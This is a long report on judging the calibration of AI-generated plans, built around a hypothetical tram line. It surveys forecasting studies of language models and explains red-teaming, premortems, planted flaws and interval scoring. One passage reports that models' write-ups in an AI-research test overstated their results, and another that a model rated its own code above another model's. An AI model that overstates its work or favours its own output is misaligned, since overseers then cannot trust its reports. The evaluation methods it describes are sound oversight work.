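The most encouraging comparison comes from Vivalt, who gave six models the registered protocols of economic studies, nearly all of them randomized trials. The models forecast each result and gave an 80% interval for it. The largest sample contained 1,459 results from 36 papers. For five models, the intervals contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of the results, and none of these figures differed significantly from 80%. Only GPT-5.1, which had the earliest training cut-off, was clearly overconfident, with intervals that contained 65.3% of the results. Wider intervals also tended to go with larger errors, so the width of an interval gave some indication of how hard the result was to predict.

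Such a test is worthless if the models already know the answers. Vivalt took several precautions against this kind of leakage:

- The study used only papers that first appeared after each model's reported cut-off date.
- It excluded a whole paper if any of its results had come out earlier, for example in a seminar abstract or a news story.
- The models had no web access or other tools, and had to report any result they remembered. They reported none for the papers in the study, but did recognize some results from papers that Vivalt had excluded.
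- Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those the models had forecast best. The models still did better than a simple average of the other papers' results.

Together these make leakage an unlikely explanation, although a model's developer may not know exactly what its training data contain.

The sample is a bigger limitation. The protocols produced 14,103 possible questions, and about one in ten passed the matching and screening. Vivalt chose studies with detailed protocols, and the models tended to do better when the protocol was longer. A protocol also gives the planned number of participants, which a model can use to estimate how much of the result will be due to chance. The model can calculate that part of the range, but no comparable calculation exists for the cost of a tram line.

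Whether the errors are small depends on the decision. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. If 20% of patients normally go into hospital, the standard deviation is 40 percentage points, so the median error is about 2 points. That is about as large as the whole effect of a nursing scheme expected to cut admissions from 20% to 18%.

Always predicting no effect produced nearly twice Astra's mean squared error (0.040 against 0.021). Vivalt also compared the models with forecasts that combined older studies of the same programme and outcome. These forecasts did worse than Astra too, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12) once Vivalt had adjusted for the larger effects in the older studies. An evaluator who has several good trials of a programme should therefore use both the trials and the model.

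Vivalt cites two other studies as background. Ashokkumar and colleagues, in a 2026 *Nature* paper, used simulated responses to predict the results of social science experiments, mostly surveys. In a 2025 study of 100 projects, DellaVigna and Vivalt found that human forecasts had some predictive power but also systematic errors. Vivalt's own study included no human forecasts of the same results, so it doesn't establish whether the models are better than experts.

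### Larger and harder quantities

The models did worse on quantities in the news. Qin and Andriushchenko gave 11 models a searchable archive of articles from January to August 2025 and asked them 1,000 questions whose answers came out between September 2025 and January 2026. No model's 90% intervals contained the correct answer 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest, at 79.1%, and DeepSeek v3.2 was lowest, at 61.5%.

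Coverage also fell as the numbers got larger. For answers between 1 and 10, most models' intervals contained more than 80% of outcomes. For answers above 100,000, most contained less than 65%, and several contained less than half. The tram's cost in pounds and its 20 million trips are both well above 100,000.

It isn't clear whether the models have trouble with large numbers or with the subjects that involve them. An evaluator can get a hint by asking for the same estimate in different units. For example, a range of 15 to 25 million trips a year should become about 41,000 to 68,000 a day. If the daily range is proportionally much wider, the size of the number is affecting the answer.

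More searching by the model is not a reason to trust its answer more. Coverage was about 86% when a model finished after one round of searching and 65% when it finished after five. Qin and Andriushchenko think the models searched longer on harder questions, which seems likely. A long record of searches behind a plan may therefore be a sign that the question was hard for the model.

The worst result came from estimation puzzles, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Epstein and colleagues asked for answers to the nearest power of ten, and the models' 99% intervals contained the correct answer only 65% of the time on average. They tested small, inexpensive models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, that were far from the best even in 2025. The result is therefore poor evidence about the model behind a new plan, but it shows that a stated confidence of 99% can be far too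 high.

The researchers also corrected the model's intervals using 500 questions with known answers. For each question, they measured how far the answer fell outside the interval, counting the distance as negative if it fell inside. They then widened all new intervals by the amount that would have covered the required share of those 500 answers. This brought coverage close to the stated level on 500 other questions.

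An evaluator could do the same with rail projects whose final costs were reported after the model's training cut-off. With 19 such projects and a target of 80%, the method takes the 16th smallest miss, because 80% of (19 + 1) is 16. If that miss is 25% of the estimated cost, the tram's interval widens by £0.25bn at each end, to between £0.70bn and £1.35bn. The guarantee of 80% coverage holds only if the tram is effectively another random draw from the same group of projects. The method also extends both ends equally, although costs are more likely to be far above an estimate than far below it.

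Models can be too cautious about an easy prediction and overconfident about a harder one, even when nothing but the difficulty changes. Michael and colleagues gave 11 models a person's sex and current age, and asked them to guess the age at which the person would die and how likely the guess was to be within a certain number of years of the correct age. The researchers calculated the true probability from official life tables. With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, the models were too cautious, with 80.5% confidence when the true probability was 92.0%.

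The models' confidence changed too little with difficulty. A model with this fault would be overconfident about a hard question, such as the cost of a tram line seven years from now, even if it looked cautious on easy ones. On the life-table test, the fault was largely absent in the five models that reason before answering. Their average confidence was 53.5% and their average score was 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for the other six.

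The confidence figures also tended to be round numbers. For the six models that don't reason first, 91% were multiples of five, compared with 61% for the others. The tram plan's five "90% likely" figures may therefore be a habit of wording rather than five separate estimates.

### Effects that surprise people

An intervention may have the opposite of the effect its plan promises. A study by He tested models on 40 policies, some of which had surprising results. In one case, a daycare fined parents for collecting their children late, after which more parents came late. The models answered that question correctly only 39% of the time, even though the daycare study is famous. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 27 percentage points on obvious effects but by only 14 points on surprising ones. He concludes that reasoning only partly corrects the models' intuitive answers.

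The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. On the three-way questions, the models got 68% of the obvious effects and 69% of the surprising ones right, so surprising effects weren't harder overall. Most of the variation was between individual policies, but these can differ in many ways besides how surprising they are. The people who checked the labels agreed only moderately about which effects were surprising. The newest OpenAI model in the study, GPT-5.2, got 94.5% of the surprising effects right, compared with 43.2% for GPT-4.1.

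All the findings dated from 2020 or earlier, so the models' training data probably covered most of them. The study also measures accuracy but not overconfidence, because it didn't collect probabilities from the models. It does suggest that the evaluator should ask the model for the chance that car traffic rises and the most likely reason, as well as a range for the fall in traffic.

### Judging its own work

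A model asked how sure it is of a plan it wrote is judging its own work, which none of the forecasting tests above involves. Barkan and colleagues studied this with programming tasks. In one experiment, models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 tasks before attempting it. All the models overestimated how often they would succeed, although most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance.

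In another experiment, researchers offered the models a series of nine contracts. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 for solving the task and lost $1 for failing, and the researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve half of them. Even after seeing their own failures, the models still expected to succeed more than half the time. Some, including the Claude Sonnet models, learned to turn down more contracts, so they earned more. The models' choices were reasonable given the probabilities they stated, but those probabilities were too high.

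These models are a year or more old, and a failed program differs from a late tram. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a newer test, by the research group Epoch AI, in which models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and the models' write-ups overstated their results. The evaluator should look at the data behind a plan's pilot study or simulation before accepting the model's summary of it.

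### Comparison with the best human forecasters

Some of the best AI systems may now forecast short-term events about as well as superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms.

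These results don't prove that the AI systems are as accurate as superforecasters. The institute acknowledged that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. The AI systems answered later questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a financial interest in the answer, objected that the 2024 forecasters had rarely updated their forecasts and had worked largely alone. Its superforecasters normally work in teams. It also said that many questions depended on looking up sport or weather data, and that the leading systems might be repeating market prices.

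The last objection matters most for plans, because there is no market price for the tram's ridership that a model could copy. Dominus (2026) calculated that by 11 August, after allowing for the number of tests, none of the 527 forecasters tested on ForecastBench had beaten the market price they were given. That was also true of the superforecasters' median, so the result doesn't distinguish people from machines.

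Good Judgment also cited Metaculus, a forecasting platform, where professional forecasters had beaten the AI systems "by a large margin". Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) reports this for its earlier tournaments. In the tournament that ran from January to April 2026, however, ten professionals led the ten best AI systems by only 1.25 points per question, which could easily be chance (p = 0.25). The lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point lead means the professionals gave about 22% more probability to what happened, and a 1.25-point lead means about 1% more. The organisers hid the professionals' forecasts so the AI systems couldn't copy them.

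The questions in that tournament resolved within a few months. The results are good evidence that an AI can judge whether a ministry will announce a grant by June, which might help with one of the tram's five steps, but much weaker evidence that it can predict passenger numbers in the tram's first full year.

### Why the results differ

The studies that compared stated confidence with outcomes used different tasks, models and levels of confidence:

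| Study | Task | Models | Stated confidence | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vivalt | Results of economic studies | Five models from 2026 | 80% | 74.7% to 82.9% |
| Vivalt | Results of economic studies | GPT-5.1 | 80% | 65.3% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Quantities in the news | 11 models | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1% |
| Michael and colleagues | Mostly quiz and exam questions | 11 models from 2025 or earlier | 88% on average | 79% |
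| Epstein and colleagues | Powers of ten | Small models | 99% | About 65% |

Part of the difference comes from the confidence level. Qin and Andriushchenko tested three models at 80%, 90% and 95%, and the shortfall in coverage grew as the level rose. Extreme values are hard to judge, so an evaluator can trust a model's P20 and P80 more than its P1 and P99. But the three models also fell short at 80%, so the level doesn't explain the whole difference.

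Newer models generally did better, both in Vivalt's study and within each company's range in Qin and Andriushchenko's, but the task also mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of five models whose 80% intervals were about right for economic studies, yet its 90% intervals contained only 74% of the quantities in the news. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model's coverage on one kind of question will hold for another. A detailed trial protocol gives a model much more information than a news question does, and an early proposal for a tram is closer to the news question.

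The time horizon differs even more. These tests had answers within about a year, and often within weeks or hours, while a large plan can depend on elections, prices and public behaviour ten years from now. None of the studies tests a model's forecast of the ten-year outcome of a plan it wrote itself, and such a test couldn't have finished yet.

An evaluator can still use the model's answers if they give more weight to those that count against the plan than to those that support it. The known errors mostly make ranges too narrow, so a range wider than the plan's is good evidence that the plan is overconfident. If the model had repeated the plan's range of £0.95bn to £1.10bn, that would have been weak support for the plan, because the same mistake could have produced both ranges.

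The evaluator should check even the wider answer against past projects. Without the plan, the model in the example put the tram's P90 at £2.10bn. The reference class for early estimates of rail projects put P80 at £2.21bn. The model's most cautious answer therefore implies less than a 10% chance that the tram will cost more than £2.21bn, compared with 20% in the reference class. Unless the model can provide evidence that this tram is less likely to overrun than most rail projects, the evaluator should use the reference class for the upper end of the range.

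## Red-teaming the plan

Past projects suggest that the tram will probably cost more than £1.10bn, but they don't show what would push this line over that figure. Red-teaming means assigning people or models to find how a plan could fail. The council can then remove some of the causes before construction and watch for the others. The exercise exposes overconfidence only if its findings change the plan's figures. If it only produces a list of forty worries, the council may believe that someone has checked the plan, even though the cost interval is still £0.95bn to £1.10bn.

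### Running the exercise

A red team for the tram might include an engineer who has built a line elsewhere, a manager from a line that went badly over budget, a bus planner, a council accountant, a resident who opposes the tram, and someone with a good forecasting record. AI models can review the plan too, preferably including one that didn't write it. The mayor's staff can answer factual questions in writing but shouldn't be members. The team should report to the evaluator, and its fee shouldn't depend on what it finds.

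Members should start with a one-page description of the tram, and each should write down how it could fail before seeing the plan's list of risks. People tend to forget causes that a list leaves out. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence* describes an experiment with hospitality managers that used a fault tree, a branching diagram of what can go wrong. Researchers removed six of the twelve causes on one branch. The managers should have moved the probability of those six to "all other", but they moved very little of it.

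The members then read the full plan, the claim table and the main sources. They estimate probabilities independently, discuss their reasons and estimate again. The evaluator keeps both sets of estimates and normally uses the median of the second. The first set is more reliable if everyone has moved towards the senior engineer's figure without learning anything new.

Keeping a record has risks. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), in *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, draw on their experience to recommend a similar exercise for US defence strategies. They warn that internal opponents may use the results against a plan, that the results may leak, and that participants may weaken the plan in a futile effort to remove all risk. They therefore ran their sessions "quietly in a trusted group and without a written record". But an evaluator needs a record, because otherwise nobody can check the team's probabilities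 later. The sponsors could hold a private session while still changing the plan, and a red team could then review the final version on the record.

### Failure paths instead of doubts

"The budget looks optimistic" is a general doubt, and the council can't do much with it. The red team should deliver failure paths, each running from a cause to a key claim that turns out false. Each path needs a probability, an effect and an early sign that it has begun:

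| Failure path | Probability | Effect | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmapped sewers under the high street force a redesign | 25% | 90% chance that cost exceeds £1.10bn | First trial pits find pipes that aren't on the map |
| A new council shortens the route | 15% | About 12 million trips instead of 20 million | Opposition party campaigns against the eastern section |
| Buses keep competing with the tram | 30% | 50% chance of fewer than 14 million trips | No agreed bus timetable a year before opening |

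The first path changes the cost range. The AI gave a 10% chance of a cost above £1.10bn. If it ignored the sewers, that figure applies only when there are none, and the overall chance is

0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.30

This moves £1.10bn from P90 to P70. To find the new P90, the evaluator asks the team what cost the tram would have a 40% chance of exceeding if the sewers are there, because 40% of 25% is 10%. If the answer is £1.35bn, and a cost that high is very unlikely without the sewers, the top of the 80% interval rises to £1.35bn while the bottom hardly changes.

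Among past rail projects, £1.10bn was at about P40, so one finding explains less than half of the gap. If the evaluator already uses the range from past projects, adding the sewers would count the same risk twice, because other lines ran into old sewers too. The evaluator should adjust that range only for findings that make this tram different from those projects, such as abandoned mine workings under the depot.

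A red team can exaggerate as well. Suppose it lists twelve independent ways the tram could go over budget, each with a 20% chance. The chance of staying within budget would then be at most 0.8¹², or about 7%. About three in ten past rail projects stayed within budget, so the team has probably set its probabilities too high or listed the same problem several times.

### Premortems

The best-known way to generate failure paths is the premortem. As Klein (2007) describes it in *Performing a Project Premortem*, the leader announces after a briefing on the plan that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure, including those they would normally be too diplomatic to mention. They take turns reading out one reason each until the list is complete, and the project manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan. The Public Health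 Foundation's *Pre Mortem Analysis* allows about an hour for this and calls for a strong facilitator.

In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing software for military planners. A member who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

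That premortem worked because participants knew things they had kept to themselves. When an AI writes the plan, there may be no project team with private doubts. The session should therefore include people who would carry out the plan, such as the engineers who would move the pipes and the manager who would run the depot.

Klein supports the method with a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He reports that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. Collins, in *The premortem*, points out that participants gave about 30% more reasons, and that the experiment did not assess the quality of those reasons. The extra reasons could be real causes or just guesses.

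An experiment that Gallop describes in *How to Catch a Black Swan* provides better evidence on quality. According to Collins, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, had 45 minutes to identify risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Each team used either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming, and experts rated the lists without knowing which. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. They were also better at identifying serious, hard-to-predict problems from the real case behind the exercise. This is close to a test of detection, but it used one scenario and only about 20 teams.

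Most other experiments measured confidence. Collins describes a 2010 study in which 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. A premortem lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or listing only cons. In *Premortem* (2020), Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott gave 53 students a plan for responding to a computer security breach. Confidence fell more after a premortem than after imagining success or doing an unrelated task. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference between premortems done alone and in groups, though a sample that small could easily miss one. Neither study tested whether lower confidence was more accurate, so a premortem might lower confidence just as much in a plan that would have worked.

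In the flu study, confidence rose most in the premortem group after the students proposed solutions. The evaluator should therefore record the red team's estimates before anyone suggests remedies, and narrow the range again only if there is evidence that a remedy works.

Premortems can also steer blame away from the planner. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot with 2,345 people, who predicted sports results or their own success at health goals and word puzzles. The premortem reduced confidence, but it also made people more likely to blame an imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck. It did not affect whether they acted to improve their results. Outsiders reviewing a tram plan have less reason to protect themselves, but its sponsors may well blame outside causes such as the weather. A simple precaution is to require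 at least half of the failure paths to begin with a decision in the plan.

EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US Energy Department sites, reviewed almost eight years of premortems and recommended the technique. In about half a day, teams had identified up to 60 risks and worked out how to handle them. But the number of risks doesn't show how many were real, and a council can't watch for 60 risks, so the red team still has to rank its findings.

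### Assumptions, dissent and outside reviews

The American research organisation RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army, and James Dewar describes the method in *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002). Reviewers look for assumptions in a plan that are "load-bearing", meaning that the plan would have to change substantially if they failed, and "vulnerable", meaning that plausible events could make them fail.

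The tram's ridership forecast may assume that the bus company will reroute its buses to feed the tram. That assumption is load-bearing because the line needs 14 million trips, and vulnerable because the company would lose passengers. The planners then choose a signpost (an early sign of failure), such as a missed deadline for the new timetable; a shaping action to make failure less likely, such as a contract with the bus company; and a hedging action to prepare for failure, such as a design that lets the city open the line in two stages. Support for the method comes mainly from long use, not controlled experiments. The method helps most with unstated assumptions, which a claim table can miss.

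Another technique is devil's advocacy, in which somebody argues against the plan regardless of what they believe. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared it with real disagreement in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). Groups that included someone who sincerely held the minority view produced more and better ideas than groups with an assigned advocate, which is a good reason to include the resident who opposes the tram. A model told to attack the plan is closer to an assigned advocate, although the experiment involved only people. Sincere opponents can also exaggerate, so they should have to give probabilities and early signs, as everyone else does.

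Some governments require outside reviews. Since 2000, Norway has had independent consultants check the cost estimates for its largest state projects before parliament approves the money, usually with a budget at about P85. According to Norway's Concept research programme, about four in five of the first projects to finish stayed within budget, close to the 85% expected from P85 budgets. There was no comparison group, and a generous budget is easier to keep to. Outside reviewers can still change a forecast considerably, as Arup did for Edinburgh's tram, although Arup relied on past projects and didn't have to identify each cause of overrun.

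### A test of AI reviewers

The best available test of AI reviewers comes from programming. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 software tasks, which typically involved changing several files. A second copy of each model then reviewed each proposed code change and estimated the chance that it was correct. The reviewer could explore the code but could not run the tests that determined whether the change was correct.

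All three models were far too confident. GPT-5.2-Codex's reviewers gave its patches a 73% chance of success on average, but only 35% worked. Underconfidence was much rarer. Across all the models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%.

The researchers then told the reviewer to look for bugs, edge cases and gaps before estimating the patch's chance of success, rather than asking whether the patch was correct. In one case, a patch that was supposed to make a book identifier appear in search results failed. The standard reviewer had found the one-line change sensible and given it an 85% chance. The bug-finding reviewer had noticed that a later piece of code would still leave the identifier out, and had given it 25%.

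Bug-finding prompts reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 percentage points and improved calibration for all three models. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 42 points to 30 for GPT, from 66 to 53 for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 37 to 24 for Claude Opus 4.5. The reviews took nearly twice as many steps, and the cost per task rose from $0.23 to $0.52.

The improved estimates were still poor. With the bug-finding prompt, GPT's average squared error was 0.31, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Giving every patch a 35% chance of success would have given an error of 0.23. For the other two models, using each model's overall success rate as the estimate for every patch would also have been more accurate, though nobody would have known the exact rates in advance.

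Agreement between models was even less reassuring. When asked to forecast success before any work had begun, all three models agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When they instead reviewed the finished patches for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were correct. The bug-finding prompt may not explain all of the improvement, because the models had not seen the patches when they made the earlier forecasts.

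### General pessimism and real detection

A red team can improve the calibration of a plan's estimates without identifying which claims are weak. Suppose a plan contains 20 claims, each rated 90% likely, and half of them turn out to be false. One red team cuts every estimate to 70%. Another cuts the estimates for the true claims to 85% and for the false ones to 55%. Both teams' estimates average 70%, which is closer than 90% to the 50% of claims that were true. But only the second team helps the council find the weak claims. The council could have made the first team's adjustment itself by subtracting 20 points from every estimate.

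Kaddour and colleagues checked for this by comparing how much the bug-finding prompt lowered confidence in patches that worked and in patches that failed:

| Model | Actual success | Standard review | Bug-finding review | Cut for patches that worked | Cut for patches that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% | 5 points | 18 points |
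| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% | 8 points | 16 points |

The bug-finding prompt made GPT more pessimistic about good and bad patches alike. Given one of each, GPT rated the good patch higher 58% of the time in its standard reviews and 55% in its bug-finding reviews, so the prompt did not make it better at telling them apart. A standard statistical correction of GPT's original estimates reduced the calibration error to 1 point, compared with 30 points for the bug-finding prompt.

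Gemini and Claude lowered their confidence more for bad patches than for good ones, which suggests that they found real faults. Claude rated the good patch higher 64% of the time, up from 55%, and Gemini did so 57% of the time, up from 51%. But with only 100 tasks, the difference between the drops in confidence for good and bad patches was not statistically significant for either model (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

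The researchers also asked Claude for estimates during the work, and its doubt was again uninformative. Its average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, below its actual success rate of 27%. Confidence fell by almost as much in attempts that failed as in those that succeeded. An evaluator who saw only the falling figures might think the model had noticed its mistakes.

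People can make the same kind of change. *Stay calibrated* (Behavioural Insights Team, 2025) cites a study in which calibration training helped overconfident intelligence analysts with estimates but made underconfident analysts less confident on some tasks. Barkan and colleagues found that a modest drop in models' overconfidence caused a large drop in the number of risky contracts the models accepted. A council that reacted in the same way to a uniformly pessimistic red team might reject good plans along with bad ones.

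### From code to public plans

Telling an AI reviewer to look for faults in a public plan, rather than asking it whether the plan is sound, is reasonable because it takes little effort. Agreement between several models shouldn't count as independent endorsements. For any reviewer, human or AI, we need to compare the cuts for sound claims with those for faulty ones, because this need doesn't depend on the subject.

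The size of the improvement may not carry over to plans. At least 65% of each model's patches failed, so almost any cut in confidence improved calibration. If 90% of a plan's routine claims are true and the AI gives them 85% confidence, the same cut would make calibration worse. The models are about a year old, and newer ones may find more faults.

A coding task is also easier to review because the reviewer has all the code and tests show within minutes whether it works. Whether a tram succeeds is partly a matter of opinion, and the decisive fact, such as a bus company's private plan to cut fares, may not be in any document. The researchers could correct GPT's errors because they knew which patches had worked, but nobody has comparable results for a hundred AI-planned tram lines.

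Using a different model as reviewer may not be enough to prevent overconfidence. On 25 tasks, every combination of reviewer and author was overconfident. GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, which Kaddour and colleagues attribute to GPT's preference for its own work. But Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own, by 91% to 72%, and GPT's patches succeeded more often across the full 100 tasks.

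### Planting known flaws

The evaluator can test the red team before the tram opens by inserting known flaws into the review copy of the plan and counting how many the team finds. These flaws could include counting the same fare income twice, removing a step from the schedule, or citing a study for a result it doesn't support. Someone outside the team should keep a sealed list of the flaws and remove them afterwards.

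Suppose the team finds 7 of 10 planted flaws and 14 real ones. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the team found 70% of them, so the plan has about 20 real flaws (14 / 0.7) and the team missed about six. Ten planted flaws give only a rough detection rate. An 80% interval for the rate runs from about 45% to 88%, which would put the total number of real flaws between 16 and 31.

The planted flaws should vary in difficulty. A team that finds ten arithmetic errors may still miss an unrealistic assumption about the bus company. The evaluator also has to count false alarms, because a team could find every planted flaw by objecting to every paragraph.

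An evaluator can also use planted flaws to repeat Kaddour and colleagues' comparison without waiting for outcomes. The evaluator takes 20 claims that have passed careful checks, damages the evidence or reasoning behind ten of them at random, and asks the team for a probability for each. The team is detecting something if its confidence is 20 points lower for the damaged claims than for the intact ones, but it is only being pessimistic if it has lowered its confidence in both groups by 20 points.

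### Comparing two teams

When nobody has planted flaws, the evaluator can have two teams review the whole plan independently and use the overlap between their lists, as with two readers' claim tables. If the first finds n₁ flaws, the second finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the teams find 12 and 10 flaws, with 6 in common. The estimated total is 20. The teams found 16 different flaws between them (12 + 10 − 6), so about four remain unseen.

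Because the numbers are small, chance can noticeably affect the estimate. An approximate 80% interval for the total is 16 to 23, so there could be anywhere from zero to seven unseen flaws. The estimate also depends on what counts as the same flaw. If a judge decides that "fares are too optimistic" and "buses will compete" are one flaw, the overlap might rise to 7 and the estimate would fall to about 17. The evaluator should set the matching rule before comparing the lists.

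Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose the plan has ten more flaws that neither team could notice, because no one on either team knows about the tunnel under the station. The lists would still contain 12 and 10 flaws with 6 in common, and the formula would still give 20, but the true total would be 30.

The same problem occurs when some flaws are merely harder to find than others. If a plan has 12 easy flaws that each team finds 75% of the time and 12 hard ones that each finds 25% of the time, each team will find 12 flaws on average. The teams will have an average of 7.5 in common, mostly easy ones, and the formula will give a total of about 19 flaws instead of 24. The formula overestimates the total if one team concentrates on engineering and the other on finance, because their lists then overlap too little.

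Even models from different companies are likely to share blind spots, given how many wrong forecasts they agreed on. A team of people and a team of models may also share some if both learned from the same published accounts of tram projects. Planting flaws in the plan can partly test for this. If each team independently misses five of ten planted flaws, about two or three of those should be the same. If they miss the same five, the estimate of four unseen flaws is probably too low.

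## Measuring calibration across many plans

To find out whether the AI's 80% ranges are generally too narrow, an evaluator has to collect forecasts from many of the AI's plans before the results come in, then score each forecast against what happened. The scoring takes minutes, but outcomes are slow to arrive, and most plans a city considers never produce any.

### Scoring probabilities and ranges

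The usual measure for a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. If four of the tram's five "90% likely" steps succeed and one fails, the average score is (4 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 5, or 0.17. Calling each step 80% likely would have scored 0.16.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best score on average by reporting what it believes. If a step's real chance of success is p and the plan states q, the expected score is

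p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term reflects how uncertain the step is, and the second is the penalty for misstating its chance of success. If a plan gives a 90% chance to a step that really has a 70% chance, its expected score is 0.25, compared with 0.21 for an accurate forecast. A few lucky results can hide a difference that small.

The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards discrimination as well as calibration. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. If seven of ten projects finish on time, a city agency that gave all ten a 70% chance of doing so scores 0.21. An agency that gave 95% to the seven on-time projects and 60% to the three late ones scores 0.11, despite its poor calibration. The evaluator should therefore check calibration separately, by grouping forecasts with similar probabilities and comparing each group's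 average probability with the share that came true.

For a range, the equivalent is the interval score, also known as the Winkler score. It adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing:

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance of the outcome outside the range)

Here l and u are the ends of the range, and α is the share of outcomes that should fall outside it. For an 80% range α is 0.2, so the penalty is ten times the distance between the outcome and the range. Raising the top of the range by £1m adds £1m to the score through the extra width, but reduces the penalty by £10m if the cost turns out well above the top. Raising it therefore lowers the expected score as long as the chance that the cost exceeds it is more than 10%, so the best place for the top is P90. Similarly, the best place for the bottom is P10.

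Here is how the AI's cost range compares with a wider one, with all scores in £bn:

| Final cost of the tram | AI's range, £0.95bn to £1.10bn | Wider range, £0.95bn to £1.70bn |
|---|---|---|
| £1.05bn | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| £1.20bn | 1.15 | 0.75 |
| £1.45bn | 3.65 | 0.75 |
| £1.90bn | 8.15 | 2.75 |

If the tram costs £1.45bn, the AI's range scores 3.65, which is 0.15 for its width plus 3.5 for missing by £0.35bn. The wider range scores 0.75. But the AI's range does better if the tram costs less than £1.16bn, so a narrow range has the advantage when the actual cost falls in or near it.

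Coverage doesn't distinguish between the two ranges, because it counts both as hits at £1.05bn. Qin and Andriushchenko point out that a range from minus infinity to infinity always has perfect coverage. Requiring exactly 80% coverage doesn't solve the problem. A planner could get almost exactly 80% by giving a range of zero to £1 trillion for four plans in every five and a range £1 wide for the fifth.

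When interval scores are in pounds, the largest projects dominate the average. Qin and Andriushchenko avoid this by taking logarithms of the outcome and both ends of the range before scoring. The tram's two scores at £1.45bn then become 2.91 and 0.58, and a £10m clinic with the same proportional errors would get the same scores. This version can't handle quantities that may be zero or negative, such as the net savings from a health reform.

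### How much twenty plans can show

Twenty plans with calibrated 80% ranges should produce about 16 hits. A calibrated planner would get 12 or fewer about 3% of the time if the plans are independent, so a result that low is fairly strong evidence of overconfidence. A better result is much weaker evidence of calibration:

| Planner's true coverage | Chance of 12 or fewer hits in 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 3% |
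| 70% | 23% |
| 60% | 58% |
| 33% | Over 99% |

Twenty plans would be enough to detect a planner as overconfident as the finance chiefs, but usually not one with 70% coverage. To have an 80% chance of detecting the second planner, with a 5% risk of wrongly judging a calibrated planner overconfident, the evaluator would need about 110 independent plans.

Large plans are rarely independent. A jump in steel prices could push twenty tram lines over budget in the same year. If the hits and misses of every pair of plans have the same correlation ρ, then n plans give as precise an estimate of coverage as this number of independent ones:

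n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Twenty plans with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 20 / 4.8, or about four, independent plans. Under the beta-binomial, one common model of shared shocks, a calibrated planner would get 12 or fewer hits about 18% of the time, so that result would be weak evidence of overconfidence. Adding plans with the same correlation would help little, because the equivalent number of independent plans can never exceed 1/ρ, which is five here.

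The formula assumes that every plan has the same chance of a hit and that every pair of plans is equally correlated. It uses the correlation between misses, which is usually lower than the correlation between costs because two costs can rise together while only one passes the top of its range.

Choosing plans from unrelated settings helps much more than adding similar ones. If the twenty plans come from four unrelated regions, five from each, and the correlation of 0.2 applies only within a region, they provide as much information as 20 / (1 + 4 × 0.2), or about 11, independent plans. An evaluator should look for plans from different countries, years and industries. Splitting each plan into ten claims is less useful than it seems, because the claims in one plan share causes too.

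### Plans that nobody adopts

The council will learn the tram's actual cost only if it builds the tram, and its decision depends partly on the AI's forecast. The plans with known outcomes are therefore not a random sample of the AI's plans.

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, simulated how much optimism selection alone could introduce into project estimates. They took 461 road and rail investments proposed for Sweden's transport plan and treated the published costs and benefits as the true ones. They then added random errors with no overall bias and selected the 100 projects with the highest apparent benefit-cost ratio. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the selected projects cost about 15% more than estimated, and their estimated benefits were about 15% too high. With a standard deviation of 50%, both figures rose to around 30%.

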